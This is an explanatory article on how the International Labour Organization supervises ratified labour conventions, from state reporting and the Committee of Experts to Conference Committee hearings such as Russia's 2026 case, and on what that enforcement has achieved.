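# How the International Labour Organization supervises ratified conventions, and what its enforcement has achieved

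## What does a state take on when it ratifies an ILO convention?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour. Its members write treaties, called conventions, on matters such as forced labour, child labour, trade union rights and working hours. A convention binds only the states that ratify, or formally consent to, it. The ILO checks whether those states do what they promised, but it has no police, cannot impose fines and has no control over trade. It relies on governments' reports on themselves, reviews by independent lawyers, public questioning and, in serious cases, formal complaints and inquiries.

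The Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919, and the organisation joined the UN system in 1946. It had 187 member states in June 2026, according to EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026), a news item from a European network of workers' organisations. The ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), which is the 1919 text with seven later amendments, sets out the organisation's rules and divides its work among three bodies.

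The International Labour Conference (the Conference) meets at least once a year. Each member sends four delegates: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The ILO calls this arrangement tripartite. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. The government nominates all four, but it must agree the employer and worker names with the most representative organisations in the country, and the Conference can refuse to admit a delegate whom the government did not choose this way. If a government sends an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer may speak but not vote.

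The Governing Body runs the organisation between Conferences. It has 56 seats in the same proportions as the Conference (28 for governments, 14 for employers, 14 for workers). Ten of the government seats go to states of "chief industrial importance". The Governing Body sets the Conference's agenda and handles complaints. The third body, the International Labour Office, is the secretariat in Geneva. A Director-General heads it, and its staff may not take instructions from any government.

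The founders wanted common rules partly because they thought injustice at work endangered peace, and partly because of competition. The preamble calls a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own, wording unchanged since the 1919 treaty, which is reprinted in the US State Department's *Section I.—Organisation of labour*. Van Thiel (2025), in *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*, reports that some scholars take this to mean that countries may undercut each other on labour costs, and others that a bad example may spread. On the first reading, a country hesitates to shorten the working day because it would lose orders to one that does not. A shared rule removes that worry only if competitors also obey it, which is why the drafters wanted members to supervise one another.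 The ILO's introduction to its standards, *Rules of the game* (2019), also argues for a level playing field, but it reports little evidence that countries which ignore the standards compete any better. If that is right, the temptation to undercut rests largely on a mistake, though governments can still act on it.

### From a vote in Geneva to a binding duty

The process starts when the Governing Body puts a proposed convention on the Conference's agenda. The Office compares law and practice across the members, sends its report to governments, employers and unions for comment, and prepares a draft. Delegates normally debate the subject at two successive Conferences, and adopting the convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. With full delegations, governments hold half the votes, so neither governments alone nor employers and workers together can pass a convention.

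The newest convention, No. 193 on platform work (taxi, delivery and online jobs that workers get through apps), followed this process. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, delegates negotiated in 2025 and 2026, and the Conference adopted the text on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the countries that voted against, and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Bangladesh among those that abstained. Under the convention, workers can request a written explanation and a review with appropriate human involvement if an automated system suspends them or leaves them unpaid. Delegates also planned a recommendation, a non-binding text with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time.

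The convention bound nobody on the day of that vote, and even states that voted for it don't have to ratify it. But every member, including the United States, must put the text before the authority that can act on it, normally parliament, within a year of the session's close, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances. The 2026 session closed on 13 June, so those deadlines fall in June and December 2027. Parliament is free to refuse. If a government never submits the text, any other member may take the matter to the Governing Body, which reports a confirmed failure to the Conference, but the Constitution provides no further penalty.

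A government ratifies by sending a signed instrument to the Director-General. The ILO (2019), in its handbook of procedures, requires an original paper document, not a photocopy. A state cannot attach reservations, the declarations by which states often exempt themselves from parts of other treaties. Under the standard closing articles, a ratification binds a state only once the Director-General has registered it, and the Director-General has the unusual power to refuse one that amounts to a reservation, as ITCILO's *Final provisions of Conventions*, a drafting guide from the ILO's training centre, explains. States have often had to revise their declarations as a result.

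A state can adjust its obligations only in ways the convention itself allows. A state ratifying Convention No. 102 on social security, for instance, chooses at least three of nine branches (such as old-age or sickness benefit) and takes on duties only for those. Some conventions also allow temporary exceptions, but a state must claim them when it ratifies. If it doesn't, the ILO registers the ratification without them, and the state can't claim them later.

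A convention usually comes into force 12 months after the second state ratifies it. For each state that ratifies later, it takes effect 12 months after that state's ratification. Delegates chose the one-year delay in 1928 to give governments time to bring their laws into line with the convention.

### What a ratifying state owes, and what the others owe

A ratifying state's central duty, set out in Article 19 of the ILO Constitution, is to take whatever action is necessary to make the convention effective. The ILO interprets this as covering practice as well as law, so a government that bans forced labour but never sends an inspector has not met its obligation. Even where a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law, the government must repeal older laws that conflict with the convention, set penalties where they are needed, and make sure that inspectors, judges and employers know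 the rule has changed. Because conventions set minimum standards, a state may not use one as a reason to reduce better protection that its workers already have.

The second duty is to report. Article 22 calls for a report every year on each ratified convention, though in practice the Governing Body spaces reports several years apart. Governments must also send copies to the main employers' and workers' organisations at home, which are best placed to contradict them.

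Ratification also exposes a state to claims under Articles 24 and 26 that it is not observing the convention, which nobody could bring if it had not ratified. Any employers' or workers' organisation can make such a claim, and so can any other state that has ratified the same convention. By ratifying, a state also gains the right to complain about other states that have ratified it.

The Constitution has no rules on withdrawing from a convention. According to ITCILO's *Drafting practice*, the rules are in each convention's closing articles, which typically allow withdrawal only once the convention has been in force for ten years. A state that leaves the ILO itself must give two years' notice and pay all its dues, and it remains bound by the conventions already in force for it.

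A member that does not ratify a convention has far fewer obligations. Under the 1919 text, once parliament had refused a convention, "no further obligation" remained. Since amendments made in 1946, the state must report, when the Governing Body asks, on its law and practice in the area and on whatever is holding up ratification. Since 1951, the tripartite Committee on Freedom of Association has also heard complaints about union rights, whether or not the state concerned has ratified the relevant conventions. Since a 1998 declaration, membership alone has carried a duty to respect a short list of fundamental rights at work.

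### The supervisory steps in order

Two committees do the routine work. The Committee of Experts, made up of 20 independent jurists, reads the reports. The tripartite Conference Committee on the Application of Standards questions selected governments each June. The later procedures start only when someone alleges a violation. The table is based on the Constitution and the ILO's *The Standards Initiative* (2016), a review of the system by the chairs of the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association.

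| Step | Who starts it | Who decides | Worst consequence for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report (Article 22) | The ratifying government, on the Governing Body's timetable | Nobody at this stage | Public criticism for a late or missing report |
| Expert comment | Committee of Experts | Committee of Experts | A published "observation" on a serious failure |
| Public discussion | Conference Committee, choosing from the experts' observations | Conference Committee | Critical conclusions, highlighted in its report to the Conference |
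| Representation (Articles 24–25) | An employers' or workers' organisation | Governing Body, usually after three of its members (one from each group) examine the claim | Publication of the claim and the reply, or conversion into a complaint |
| Complaint (Article 26) | Another state that ratified the same convention, a Conference delegate, or the Governing Body itself | Governing Body | A Commission of Inquiry |
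| Commission of Inquiry (Articles 26–29) | Governing Body | Three independent members | Published findings, with recommendations and a deadline |
| World Court (Articles 29–32) | A government concerned in the complaint | International Court of Justice | A final ruling that upholds, changes or overturns the Commission's findings |
| Article 33 | Governing Body, once the deadline has passed | Conference | A resolution recommending action against the state |

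A case does not have to go through these steps in order. A worker delegate at the Conference can file an Article 26 complaint against a state that has never faced a representation. But each further step requires a decision that the Constitution rarely obliges anyone to make. The Governing Body "may" pass a representation to the government, "may" appoint a Commission of Inquiry, and "may" recommend action under Article 33, so a majority can choose to continue discussions instead. Half the voting members represent governments, some of which have their own reports under review.

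All members, even those with no part in the dispute, must give a Commission of Inquiry any relevant information they hold. The Director-General must publish the Commission's report. Each government concerned then has three months to say whether it accepts the recommendations and, if not, whether it will take the case to the World Court, whose decision is final. A government under Article 33 measures can ask for a new Commission to verify that it has complied. If the finding is in its favour, the Governing Body must recommend that the measures end.

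### No fines, no automatic sanctions, no suspension

The ILO Constitution provides no power to fine a state, and a breach of a convention does not trigger trade penalties. A member cannot lose its seat or its vote for violating a convention, however serious the violation. It can lose its vote if its unpaid dues reach two full years of contributions, though the Conference may still let it vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

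The ILO's original rules allowed economic sanctions. Under the 1919 articles, reprinted in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Procedure (Art. 400 to 420)*, a Commission of Inquiry was to indicate any "measures of an economic character" that other governments would be justified in taking against a defaulting state. If the state still ignored the recommendations, any other member could take those measures. No member had to, and none ever did so under these articles. Charnovitz (2019), in *The Lost History of the ILO's Trade Sanctions*, shows that later scholars largely forgot these provisions. Van Thiel cites some who believed that the sanctions proposals of 1919 never reached the Constitution at all. The treaty text shows that they did, except for the toughest proposal, which would have required every member to apply a sanction automatically.

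According to van Thiel, members left the power unused partly because nobody knew how large the sanctions might be, and governments feared a full blockade or a general boycott. There was also a dilemma that the drafters had argued over from the beginning. An organisation with hard penalties would attract fewer members and adopt more timid conventions, while one that relied on persuasion could bring in nearly everybody. The commission that drafted the treaty's labour chapter had leaned towards persuasion, explaining that it had designed the procedures "to avoid the imposition of penalties, except in the last resort". The ILO has since grown from 42 members to 187, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since the number of independent states has also multiplied.

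In the mid-1940s members removed the economic clauses, leaving only the single sentence of Article 33. It lets the Governing Body propose to the Conference whatever steps it considers "wise and expedient" to make the state comply. This wording allows the Conference to urge members to put economic pressure on a state, but any member may ignore the request. The Conference has used the article three times, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025.

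## How does regular reporting show whether states comply?

Article 33 cases are rare, and the ILO does almost all of its supervision through written reports. Governments report on the conventions they have ratified, and the Committee of Experts compares these reports with what each convention requires. The ILO asked for 1,913 reports in 2025, according to *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026), the Arabic edition of the committee's annual general report. The committee acknowledges there that the system depends mainly on what governments report. This makes it easier to spot a defective law than to find out how employers treat people.

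### Who the experts are

In the ILO's first years, reports went straight to the full Conference, which soon had too many to read. In 1926 the Conference decided to set up the Conference Committee and asked the Governing Body to appoint a technical committee alongside it. According to Nunes Chaib's encyclopedia entry *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations* (2017), members intended jurists to do the legal analysis and the tripartite committee then to take a more political view of the results.

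The Committee of Experts first met in 1927, with eight members. Its job was to point out incomplete reports, note where states understood the same convention differently, and write technical reports for the Director-General. According to the Conference record of 1926, the committee would have "no judicial capacity" and could not favor one interpretation of a convention over another. That power belonged to a Commission of Inquiry or the World Court.

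In 1944 the Conference Committee argued that supervisors should check practice as well as legislation, and broader terms of reference followed in 1947. Today the experts describe their opinions as non-binding, but they maintain that they have to determine what a convention means in order to apply it. This position has led to a long dispute over the right to strike.

The committee has had 20 members since the 1970s. The Director-General proposes candidates, and the Governing Body appoints them for three-year terms, up to a total of 15 years. Members sit as individuals and do not represent their governments. Nunes Chaib found no clear objective criteria for choosing them beyond independence, integrity and knowledge of labour or international law, and noted that most had been men. At the December 2025 session there were ten women and ten men, from 20 countries.

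Some committee members have held high office. Two of the four who joined in 2025 were Rosalinda Vélez Juárez, a former labour minister of Mexico, and Athalia Molokomme, a former attorney general of Botswana who later served as its ambassador in Geneva. Such experience helps members judge what a ministry could have done, but their independence then depends on detaching themselves from their former employers. In a statement for its centenary, the committee committed its members to avoiding even apparent conflicts of interest and to keeping its deliberations secret for life. It also refuses to discuss specific cases directly with individual governments, because doing so would compromise its independence. When several governments asked for more frequent exchanges in 2025, the committee repeated this position and reminded them that the ILO can give them technical help with reporting and compliance.

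### From a ministry's report to a published comment

Nepal's record on Convention No. 98 is a useful example. The convention protects workers from being dismissed or otherwise punished for belonging to a union, and requires states to encourage voluntary collective bargaining.

Under Article 22, a government sends its report to the Office between 1 June and 1 September of the year it is due. The first report after ratification must be detailed. Later reports are usually simplified. In these, the ministry lists new laws, answers questions about practice using evidence such as statistics, inspection results and court decisions, and replies to the experts' previous questions. The experts or the Conference Committee can also ask for a report early.

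Under Article 23, the employers' and workers' organisations that receive copies of the report can comment through the government or write directly to the Office. The Office passes direct submissions to the government so that it can reply before the experts look at them, except in unusual cases. The ILO received 856 comments from these organisations in 2025. A union can use its comments to describe dismissals that a ministry leaves out. Over the past three years, every country has given the ILO information about sending out copies, but sending a copy to unions that the government controls adds little.

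The Office next assigns each report to the expert responsible for that group of conventions. The experts study their files individually and then meet in Geneva. Nunes Chaib describes a first week in which each expert works alone, deciding where to ask for information and where to criticise, and a second in which the whole committee goes through the drafts and tries to agree on the wording. The 2025 session ran from 1 to 13 December, and the committee decided by consensus. An equal split of that year's incoming reports would have given each expert about 70, plus some 40 submissions from unions and employers. The Office's lawyers therefore do much of the preparation. The experts do not inspect workplaces or question witnesses as part of this routine.

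The experts can respond to a file in one of three ways. They may see no need for further comment, as in 228 cases in 2025. If information is missing or the point is technical, they send the government a direct request. These requests don't appear in the annual report, but anyone can read them in the ILO's online database. The experts generally keep observations for serious or long-standing failures, and publish them in the annual report that goes to the Conference.

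Nepal received an observation. The Conference Committee had already questioned its government about Convention 98 in June 2025, so the experts also checked what it had done in response. Diplomat Nepal's *ILO calls for continued alignment of Nepal’s labour laws with international standards* (2026), which draws on a statement by the ILO's Nepal office, lists what they asked for:

- stronger legal protection against anti-union discrimination, with more effective enforcement
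- free and voluntary collective bargaining
- independent and transparent arbitration
- changes to the law, worked out in consultation with employers and unions

Most of this concerns legislation, which the experts can read themselves. Enforcement is harder to judge from Geneva. A government can send the text of an amended act, but to show that a dismissed union member would now get her job back, it needs court judgments or inspection records, and someone must have collected them.

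An observation can contain praise as well as criticism. In the same annual report's observations on child labour in Nepal, the experts want the government to clearly ban hazardous work for everyone under 18, improve inspection on farms and in the informal economy, and do more in high-risk industries such as brick kilns. They also credit it with carrying out its 2018–2028 plan against child labour and adopting a children's policy in 2024.

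When a problem is pressing, the experts add a note, called a footnote, at the end of their comment. A single footnote asks the government to report early, and a double footnote also asks it to give full details to the next Conference. When deciding whether to add one, the experts consider how serious and urgent the problem is, how long it has lasted and how well the government has replied. In December 2025 they gave double footnotes to Eritrea on forced labour, Mali on the worst forms of child labour and Russia on freedom of association.

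In June 2025 the employer members of the Conference Committee questioned whether the distinction between direct requests and observations was clear or useful. They proposed abolishing direct requests and leaving the Office to ask for any clarification. Worker members defended direct requests as a legitimate way of maintaining dialogue with governments. The change would take much of this work away from the experts, who wrote 1,025 direct requests and 613 observations in 2025.

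### What the reporting figures can show

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the ILO asked for | 1,909 | 1,913 |
| Arrived by the 1 September deadline | 809 (42.4%) | 1,050 (54.9%) |
| Arrived by the end of the experts' session | 1,405 (73.6%) | 1,417 (74.1%) |
| First reports after ratification | 43 of 81 | 55 of 87 |

The share of reports that arrived on time rose sharply in 2025, but the share that arrived at all barely changed. In total, 496 reports were missing and 367 were late. When a report is late, the experts may have to postpone examining it to another year, and unions and employers have less time to respond to it.

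A missing report is weak evidence of a violation. The experts think that long gaps usually come from administrative or similar difficulties, and the ten countries that owed a first report for two years or more included small states such as Antigua and Barbuda, Comoros, Saint Lucia, Tonga and Vanuatu. Syria sent more than 40 overdue reports in 2025, clearing a ten-year backlog with the Office's help. Wealthy governments fall short too, with Canada, Singapore and the United States among those that left all or most of the experts' outstanding comments unanswered.

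Still, a government can hide violations by not reporting. HaitiLibre's *Haiti in «serious deficiency» of compliance (ILO)* counts 16 overdue Haitian reports and notes that the government has sent nothing on Convention 98 since 2014, while allegations of anti-union dismissals in the textile industry persist. The experts commented on Haiti despite the missing reports. Since 2017 they have also sent "urgent appeals", which warn a government that they may examine its record at their next session using whatever information they have. In 2025 they sent these appeals to seven states, each at least three years late with a first report.

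The number of comments does not measure how many violations there are. A direct request may only ask for a missing statistic, and countries that ratify more conventions have more reports to comment on. A country with free unions is also likely to attract more complaints, and so more comments, than one whose workers are afraid to write to Geneva. Readers can therefore learn very little about which of two countries treats workers better by comparing the number of observations against them. Employer members read the number of comments as proof of widespread non-compliance, and blame governments for ratifying without first checking that they could comply. Some of that may be right.

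### Counting progress

Since 1964 the committee has also kept a list of what the ILO calls cases of progress. The experts express "satisfaction" when a government, after their comments on a particular point, brings its law or practice closer to the convention. They express "interest" in changes that are still under way but look promising. They recorded satisfaction in 25 cases in 24 countries in December 2025, and the ILO puts the total since 1964 at more than 3,000.

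In each case something changed, usually a statute or a regulation. But each case covers only one point, and the same government may be complying poorly with the rest of the convention.

The list can't show that the experts caused a change, because it records only that they commented and the government later acted. They often repeat a comment for many years, so almost any reform on that point will come after one, even if the reform began as a new government's campaign promise or a trading partner's demand. The experts welcomed Nepal's 2024 children's policy, for example, and ILO comments may have helped bring it about, but so may Nepali campaigners, foreign donors or ministers who wanted the policy anyway. To credit supervision, one would need to know what the government would have done without it, or at least compare that government with similar ones that received no comment. Statistical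 studies attempt this, but they have problems of their own.

The count can also understate the ILO's influence. It leaves out cases where a state repeals a bad law before ratifying to avoid criticism, or where a minister drops a bill after a union warns that the experts will object. Dividing the 25 cases by the 613 observations doesn't give a success rate of 4 per cent, because a reform may respond to a comment made ten years earlier and many observations repeat old ones. The list is best used to find cases to investigate. A researcher can then look up the comments, the government's replies and the parliamentary debates to see whether the people who changed the law mentioned the ILO.

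### One report for each subject from 2027

The Governing Body has lengthened the gaps between reports in stages. In 2009 it moved the fundamental conventions (those on union rights, forced labour, child labour, discrimination, and safety and health) from a two-year to a three-year cycle. Since 2018 reports on most other conventions have been due every six years, but the four "governance" conventions, on labour inspection, employment policy and tripartite consultation, followed the three-year cycle.

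Even so, reporting could be heavy and repetitive, because each convention had its own form. A state that had ratified the four conventions on equal pay, discrimination, workers with family responsibilities, and violence and harassment filled in four forms. Slides from the ILO's *Normative Webinar* (2025) show that Mexico would have had to report on 23 conventions in 2027 alone. Governments also told the experts that their comments were too long and not practical enough.

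In November 2025 the Governing Body approved a new reporting system, which the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) summarises. Governments will write one "thematic implementation report" for each of 15 subjects, answering questions only on the conventions they have ratified. From 2027 they will submit these reports through an online application, and the Governing Body set aside about US$700,000 for its computing costs. The experts hope to reply with a single comment on each subject.

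| First reports | Subjects | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Freedom of association and bargaining; forced labour; child labour; equality and violence at work; safety and health; employment and social policy | Every three years for fundamental and governance conventions, every six for the others |
| 2027 | Labour inspection and administration | Every four years |
| 2027 | Wages; maritime work | Every six years |
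| 2028 | Social security and maternity; indigenous peoples; migrant workers | Every six years |
| 2029 | Working time; fishers; particular occupations, such as nurses and domestic workers | Every six years |

Under the new timetable, Mexico will write three reports in 2027, covering 12 conventions. Between 2027 and 2034 it will write 22 thematic reports, instead of the 83 separate ones required under the old timetable. Much of that drop comes from combining forms, so Mexico's legal duties stay the same. Whether the experts learn as much as before depends on how fully ministries answer the longer questionnaires.

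The year 2026 falls between the two systems. According to the ILO's May 2026 slides, *The Future of Reporting*, the only reports due this year are first reports after ratification, early reports requested by the experts, and reports requested by the Conference Committee or the Governing Body. The experts also changed some of their requests for early reports, to Benin, Oman, the Philippines, Portugal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and suspended urgent appeals except over first reports. A government that owed none of these reports had no regular report to write, even if its record worsened in 2026. The 2026 reporting rate won't be comparable with earlier years because it will cover far fewer reports, many of them from countries with known problems.

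The lasting risks lie in the details. If a government skips a thematic report, the experts lose information on several conventions at once. A combined comment may also give less room to a fault under one particular convention. The two main conventions on labour inspection move from a three-year to a four-year cycle, although inspectors' records are among the few sources that show what happens in practice. (The convention on labour administration gains from the same change, moving from six years to four.)

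The reform could also reduce public access to information. The ILO's May slides list public access to information on national laws as an aim, but under the rule the Governing Body adopted, only other governments will be able to see the information in a thematic report for now, and only after the experts have examined it. The reporting government can also mark parts of it "restricted". Unions and employers at home keep their right to a copy under Article 23, but foreign unions and journalists get no such access. Many of the government representatives who met the experts in December 2025 stressed the importance of publishing the reports, and the Governing Body has left the rule open to review.

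Nepal will be among the first to use the new form. In 2025 the experts wrote separate observations on its collective bargaining and its tripartite consultation, and its government is due to answer both in a single report in 2027.

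## What happens when a government is called before the Conference committee?

In June 2025 Nepal's government had to defend its record on Convention 98 in person before the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards. The committee sits for most of each yearly Conference. Its members leave the legal analysis to the experts and ask the government what it will do about the experts' findings.

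*Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* (Joyce, 2026) traces the committee partly to a proposal by Alfred O'Rahilly, an Irish government delegate in the mid-1920s. Joyce represented Irish unions at the 2026 session, where the committee marked its centenary. That June it heard 23 country cases, about one for every 27 of the experts' latest observations.

### How 613 observations became 23 hearings

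The employers' and workers' groups choose the cases in two rounds. About a month before the Conference, they publish a preliminary list of 40. Instituto Cuesta Duarte (2026), a Uruguayan trade union research institute, noted in May that Uruguay was on it. The early notice gives a government time to collect its documents and a reason to settle with its unions or employers before the groups make the final choice. When the Conference opens, the two groups' spokespersons, who are also the committee's vice-chairs, agree on the final list and the committee adopts it. Governments can ask the vice-chairs to explain the choice but take no part in the bargaining.

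Under the committee's working methods, the negotiators should consider factors including how serious and persistent the failure is, how well the government has replied, what happened at earlier hearings and whether a discussion is likely to help. They should also balance the list between regions, between rich and poor countries, and between fundamental and technical conventions. These aims can conflict. If most of the worst records in a given year came from one region, a list based on seriousness alone would be unbalanced. The negotiators don't publish scores, so outsiders can't tell why one country stayed on the list and another came off.

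The two groups also want different cases. Unions tend to push for hearings on dismissed organisers, banned unions and broken strikes. Employers push for cases where a state interferes with business associations or, in their view, favours unions in bargaining, as they have long complained a 2009 Uruguayan law does. The two groups must agree on the list of cases. In 2012 they failed to agree, and the committee heard no country cases.

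The experts control a few of the places, because the groups accept every case that the experts mark with a double footnote. In 2026 the committee heard all three such cases (Eritrea, Mali and Russia), which left the groups to choose the other 20 by bargaining.

The final list left out 17 of the 40 candidates. The EU spoke in many of the hearings, and EEAS's *ILC114* (2026), a series from the EU's diplomatic service, reproduces its statements. These and a report by the Philippine news site Radar (2026) identify twelve of the cases that stayed:

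| Subject | Countries on the final list |
|---|---|
| Freedom of association (No. 87) | Kyrgyzstan, Liberia, Panama, Russia |
| Collective bargaining (No. 98) | Nigeria, Philippines |
| Forced labour (Nos. 29 and 105) | Eritrea, Libya, Turkmenistan |
| Child labour (Nos. 138 and 182) | Laos, Mali, Syria |

All twelve concern fundamental conventions. At most 11 places were left for the other subjects the ILO regulates, such as wages and social security. A government that breaks a technical convention therefore has a good chance of never having to explain itself to the committee, even if the experts criticise it for years.

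### The hearing on Russia

The committee took up Russia's record on Convention 87 on 9 June 2026. In these hearings the government speaks first, and it may also send written information beforehand. The workers' and employers' spokespersons respond. Worker and employer delegates from the country itself speak next, so a union leader can contradict a minister from the same country minutes later. Other delegates who have asked to speak then follow.

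The EU spoke for its 27 members and eight other states, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Its statement, as recorded by the EEAS, drew mostly on the experts' observation. The EU said that Russia's prosecutor general had declared several international union organisations "undesirable", among them the International Transport Workers' Federation and IndustriALL Global Union. This allegedly restricted what their Russian affiliates could do. Article 5 of the convention gives unions the right to join international organisations and, in the experts' view, to take part in their activities and accept legitimate financial help from them. The EU also said that prisoners working under employment contracts appeared unable to join unions, and it regretted that Russia had taken no steps to let unions criticise economic policy without risking dissolution.

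On 9 April, the offices of several Russian unions were searched, and equipment and documents were seized. One of the unions was the Confederation of Labour of Russia, which had sent comments to the experts. The experts had finished their work in December, but a hearing can bring a file up to date with later events like these.

The EU also asked Russia to amend its railway law so that rail workers could strike, with a negotiated minimum service. Employers have long denied that Convention 87 covers strikes, so it is hard to include a demand like this in conclusions that employers and workers must both support.

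After the debate, the government replies and the two spokespersons say what they want the conclusions to contain. The vice-chairs then draft the conclusions together, and the committee adopts them at a later sitting. They are usually short and may ask a government to amend a law, investigate an attack on a union or send the experts information by a set date.

In harder cases the committee can ask a government to accept a mission, in which ILO officials or a tripartite delegation visit the country, meet ministers, employers and unions, and report back. The government can refuse them entry. The committee can also mark a case as especially grave by putting its conclusions in a "special paragraph" of its report to the full Conference. This carries no penalty, but the negotiators take it into account when they draw up later lists of cases, which makes another hearing more likely.

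### Forced votes and special sittings

The committee normally adopts its conclusions by consensus. According to EEAS, two governments broke with this practice in 2026 by insisting on a vote on the conclusions in their cases, one of them for the third time, and the EU expressed regret about this in the closing debate. Both governments lost the vote. Turkey's Ministry of Labour and Social Security reports in *Within the framework of the 114th International Labour Conference* (2026) that the committee adopted the conclusions on the cases it had discussed.

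Governments that forced a vote on the committee's conclusions had little chance of winning. Unlike the full Conference, the committee weights its votes so that each of the three groups has the same strength, which means employers and workers who have agreed a text can outvote all the governments together. A government that loses can still tell its public that the conclusions were contested, and it learns which states will side with it. If forced votes became routine, conclusions would look less like the joint view of all three groups and more like the opinion of a majority, which is easier to dismiss.

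The committee also held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, the two countries under Article 33 resolutions. These sittings did not count toward the 23 ordinary cases.

### Does politics decide who gets listed?

Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, calls the committee "a political, tripartite organ", which is hard to dispute. A more serious charge is that negotiators protect friends and pick on countries with little influence. They could do this because they bargain in private over loosely worded criteria. The defence is that employers and unions do the bargaining, not governments, so a foreign ministry can't simply trade its vote on another state's case for protection of its own. Employers and unions also have opposed interests, so each can resist the other's attempts to protect its friends.

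The lists give this defence some support. A statement on the June 2023 session by the International Trade Union Confederation, which appears in Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO*, names the United Kingdom among the governments under scrutiny, along with Indonesia, Guinea-Bissau and Costa Rica. Wealth and influence didn't keep the British government off the list. However, Costa Rica was listed because it had not developed a national employment policy six years after the ILO urged it to. That is much less serious than forced labour, and balancing the list by subject gave it a place that a worse case could have had.

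The best systematic evidence comes from *Naming and Shaming* (2018), a dissertation by the political scientist Faradj Koliev, partly written with James Lebovic. It covers the ILO's public criticism of states from 1989 to 2011 and combines statistical tests with process tracing, which follows the steps of a decision to see what produced it. If the ILO chose its targets mainly for political reasons, a country's power and alliances should explain who gets criticised better than its treatment of workers does. Koliev found that the ILO used shaming to punish violators of labour standards, and concluded that it could resist the politicisation that other researchers had found in other international organisations.

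Koliev also found that the governments that join in criticising others are mainly democracies. A hearing can therefore look like a group of democracies lecturing a rival, even when the country belongs on the list, and Russia's may have looked that way to its government. The two findings are compatible because governments choose whether to speak but don't choose the cases.

The selection result is an average over 23 years, so even if most listed countries were real violators, negotiators may have spared some equally bad ones. The data end in 2011, the year before the groups failed to agree on a list, so they can't show whether the bargaining has worked as well since. This kind of test also needs a separate measure of how each country treats its workers, which is least reliable where nobody can safely report abuse.

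Silence from unions also affects which governments are selected. Debre and Koliev, in *Critical, co-opted, coerced?*, studied the comments that unions and employers sent to the experts between 1994 and 2023. Unions became more likely to complain when a democracy began to erode, but less likely when an already authoritarian state became harsher. The decline occurred only on conventions about core freedoms, such as the right to organise and bargain, and international union federations did not make up for this decline.

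This could skew the list before any bargaining starts, since comments from unions help the experts and the negotiators decide which cases matter. Eritrea, Laos and Turkmenistan were still on the 2026 list, but over forced labour and child labour, where Debre and Koliev found no such drop. Russia was listed over union rights. Its unions had kept sending comments, and some then had their offices searched. On this evidence, the bargaining between employers and workers protects fairly well against governments doing each other favours, but it does much less for workers whose unions have stopped sending comments to the ILO.

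### What a listed government loses

Legally, a place on the list is an invitation to explain, and the committee has reached no conclusion when it adopts the list. Radar nevertheless called the Philippines' place on the 2026 list a "sanction". The Philippines had also been listed in 2023 and 2024, over Convention 87, but not in 2025. A local labour group blamed its return on growing resistance to workers' demands, and Radar pointed to the harassment of striking restaurant workers and bargaining delays at the telecoms company PLDT. A country may come off the list because it improved or because other cases seemed more pressing.

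Radar suggested that listing might put off investors, especially from the EU, but named none who had left. The trade link is more concrete, because Philippine exporters pay reduced EU tariffs under a scheme that requires their government to implement the ILO's basic conventions, and EU officials use ILO findings when they review the government's record. Menashe found that trade agreements, company codes of conduct and other schemes outside the ILO increasingly rely on its standards and monitoring. That gives a listed government a reason to worry about what ends up in the record. However, Menashe's evidence concerns the ILO's system as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of being called to a hearing.

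Much of the political damage to a government called before the committee is probably domestic. Koliev found that ILO criticism had most effect on democracies with strong and united unions, which can quote the committee's conclusions to journalists, judges and opposition parties. A government without such critics has less to fear from being called.

A government may also try to silence its critics. The Panamanian construction union SUNTRACS had told the experts that the authorities were detaining its leaders and restricting its finances, according to SUNTRACS's *Informe de la OIT sobre Panamá* (2026), an extract from the experts' comments. While the committee was discussing Panama in June, the headquarters of CONUSI, a Panamanian union confederation, was raided, as Joyce reports. The workers' group called the raid a direct reprisal against the Panamanian union leaders taking part. That is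 one side's account, and the timing alone doesn't prove the motive. Whatever the motive, the raid could discourage union leaders from testifying next year.

Other governments try to avoid the hearing. The working methods put double-footnoted cases first, but the EEAS records that in 2026 one government, which the EU did not name, did not make itself available as planned. It may have been Russia, since the committee heard Russia's double-footnoted case on 9 June, four days after ordinary cases such as Nigeria's and Libya's. The committee got through every case, so delay did not remove any country from the agenda.

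A government can avoid a debate on its case by sending no delegation to the Conference. The committee then does not discuss the substance and only notes in its report how important the unanswered questions are, though the government gives up its votes at that year's Conference. If the government sends a delegation but skips its hearing, the committee can discuss the case without it.

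## How can the ILO review states that have not ratified?

A government comes before the Conference Committee when it has ratified a convention and the experts have criticised how it applied it. A government that never ratified the convention avoids this review. China and the United States have ratified neither Convention 87 nor Convention 98, the two main conventions on union rights. Helfer, in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, uses the term "participation deficit" for the general problem that treaties based on consent can't make every state whose conduct matters join.

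The ILO reviews states that have not ratified a convention mainly through the Committee on Freedom of Association and the 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work. Both apply to all member states, whether or not they have ratified the relevant conventions.

### Why membership alone was enough

In January 1950 the Governing Body, after negotiating with the UN's Economic and Social Council, set up a panel of independent investigators called the Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission. In November 1951 the Governing Body created the tripartite Committee on Freedom of Association to decide which allegations the Commission should investigate. Sending a case to the Commission normally requires the accused government's consent, which governments have seldom given. The committee can examine a case itself without that consent, so its own examinations became the main procedure.

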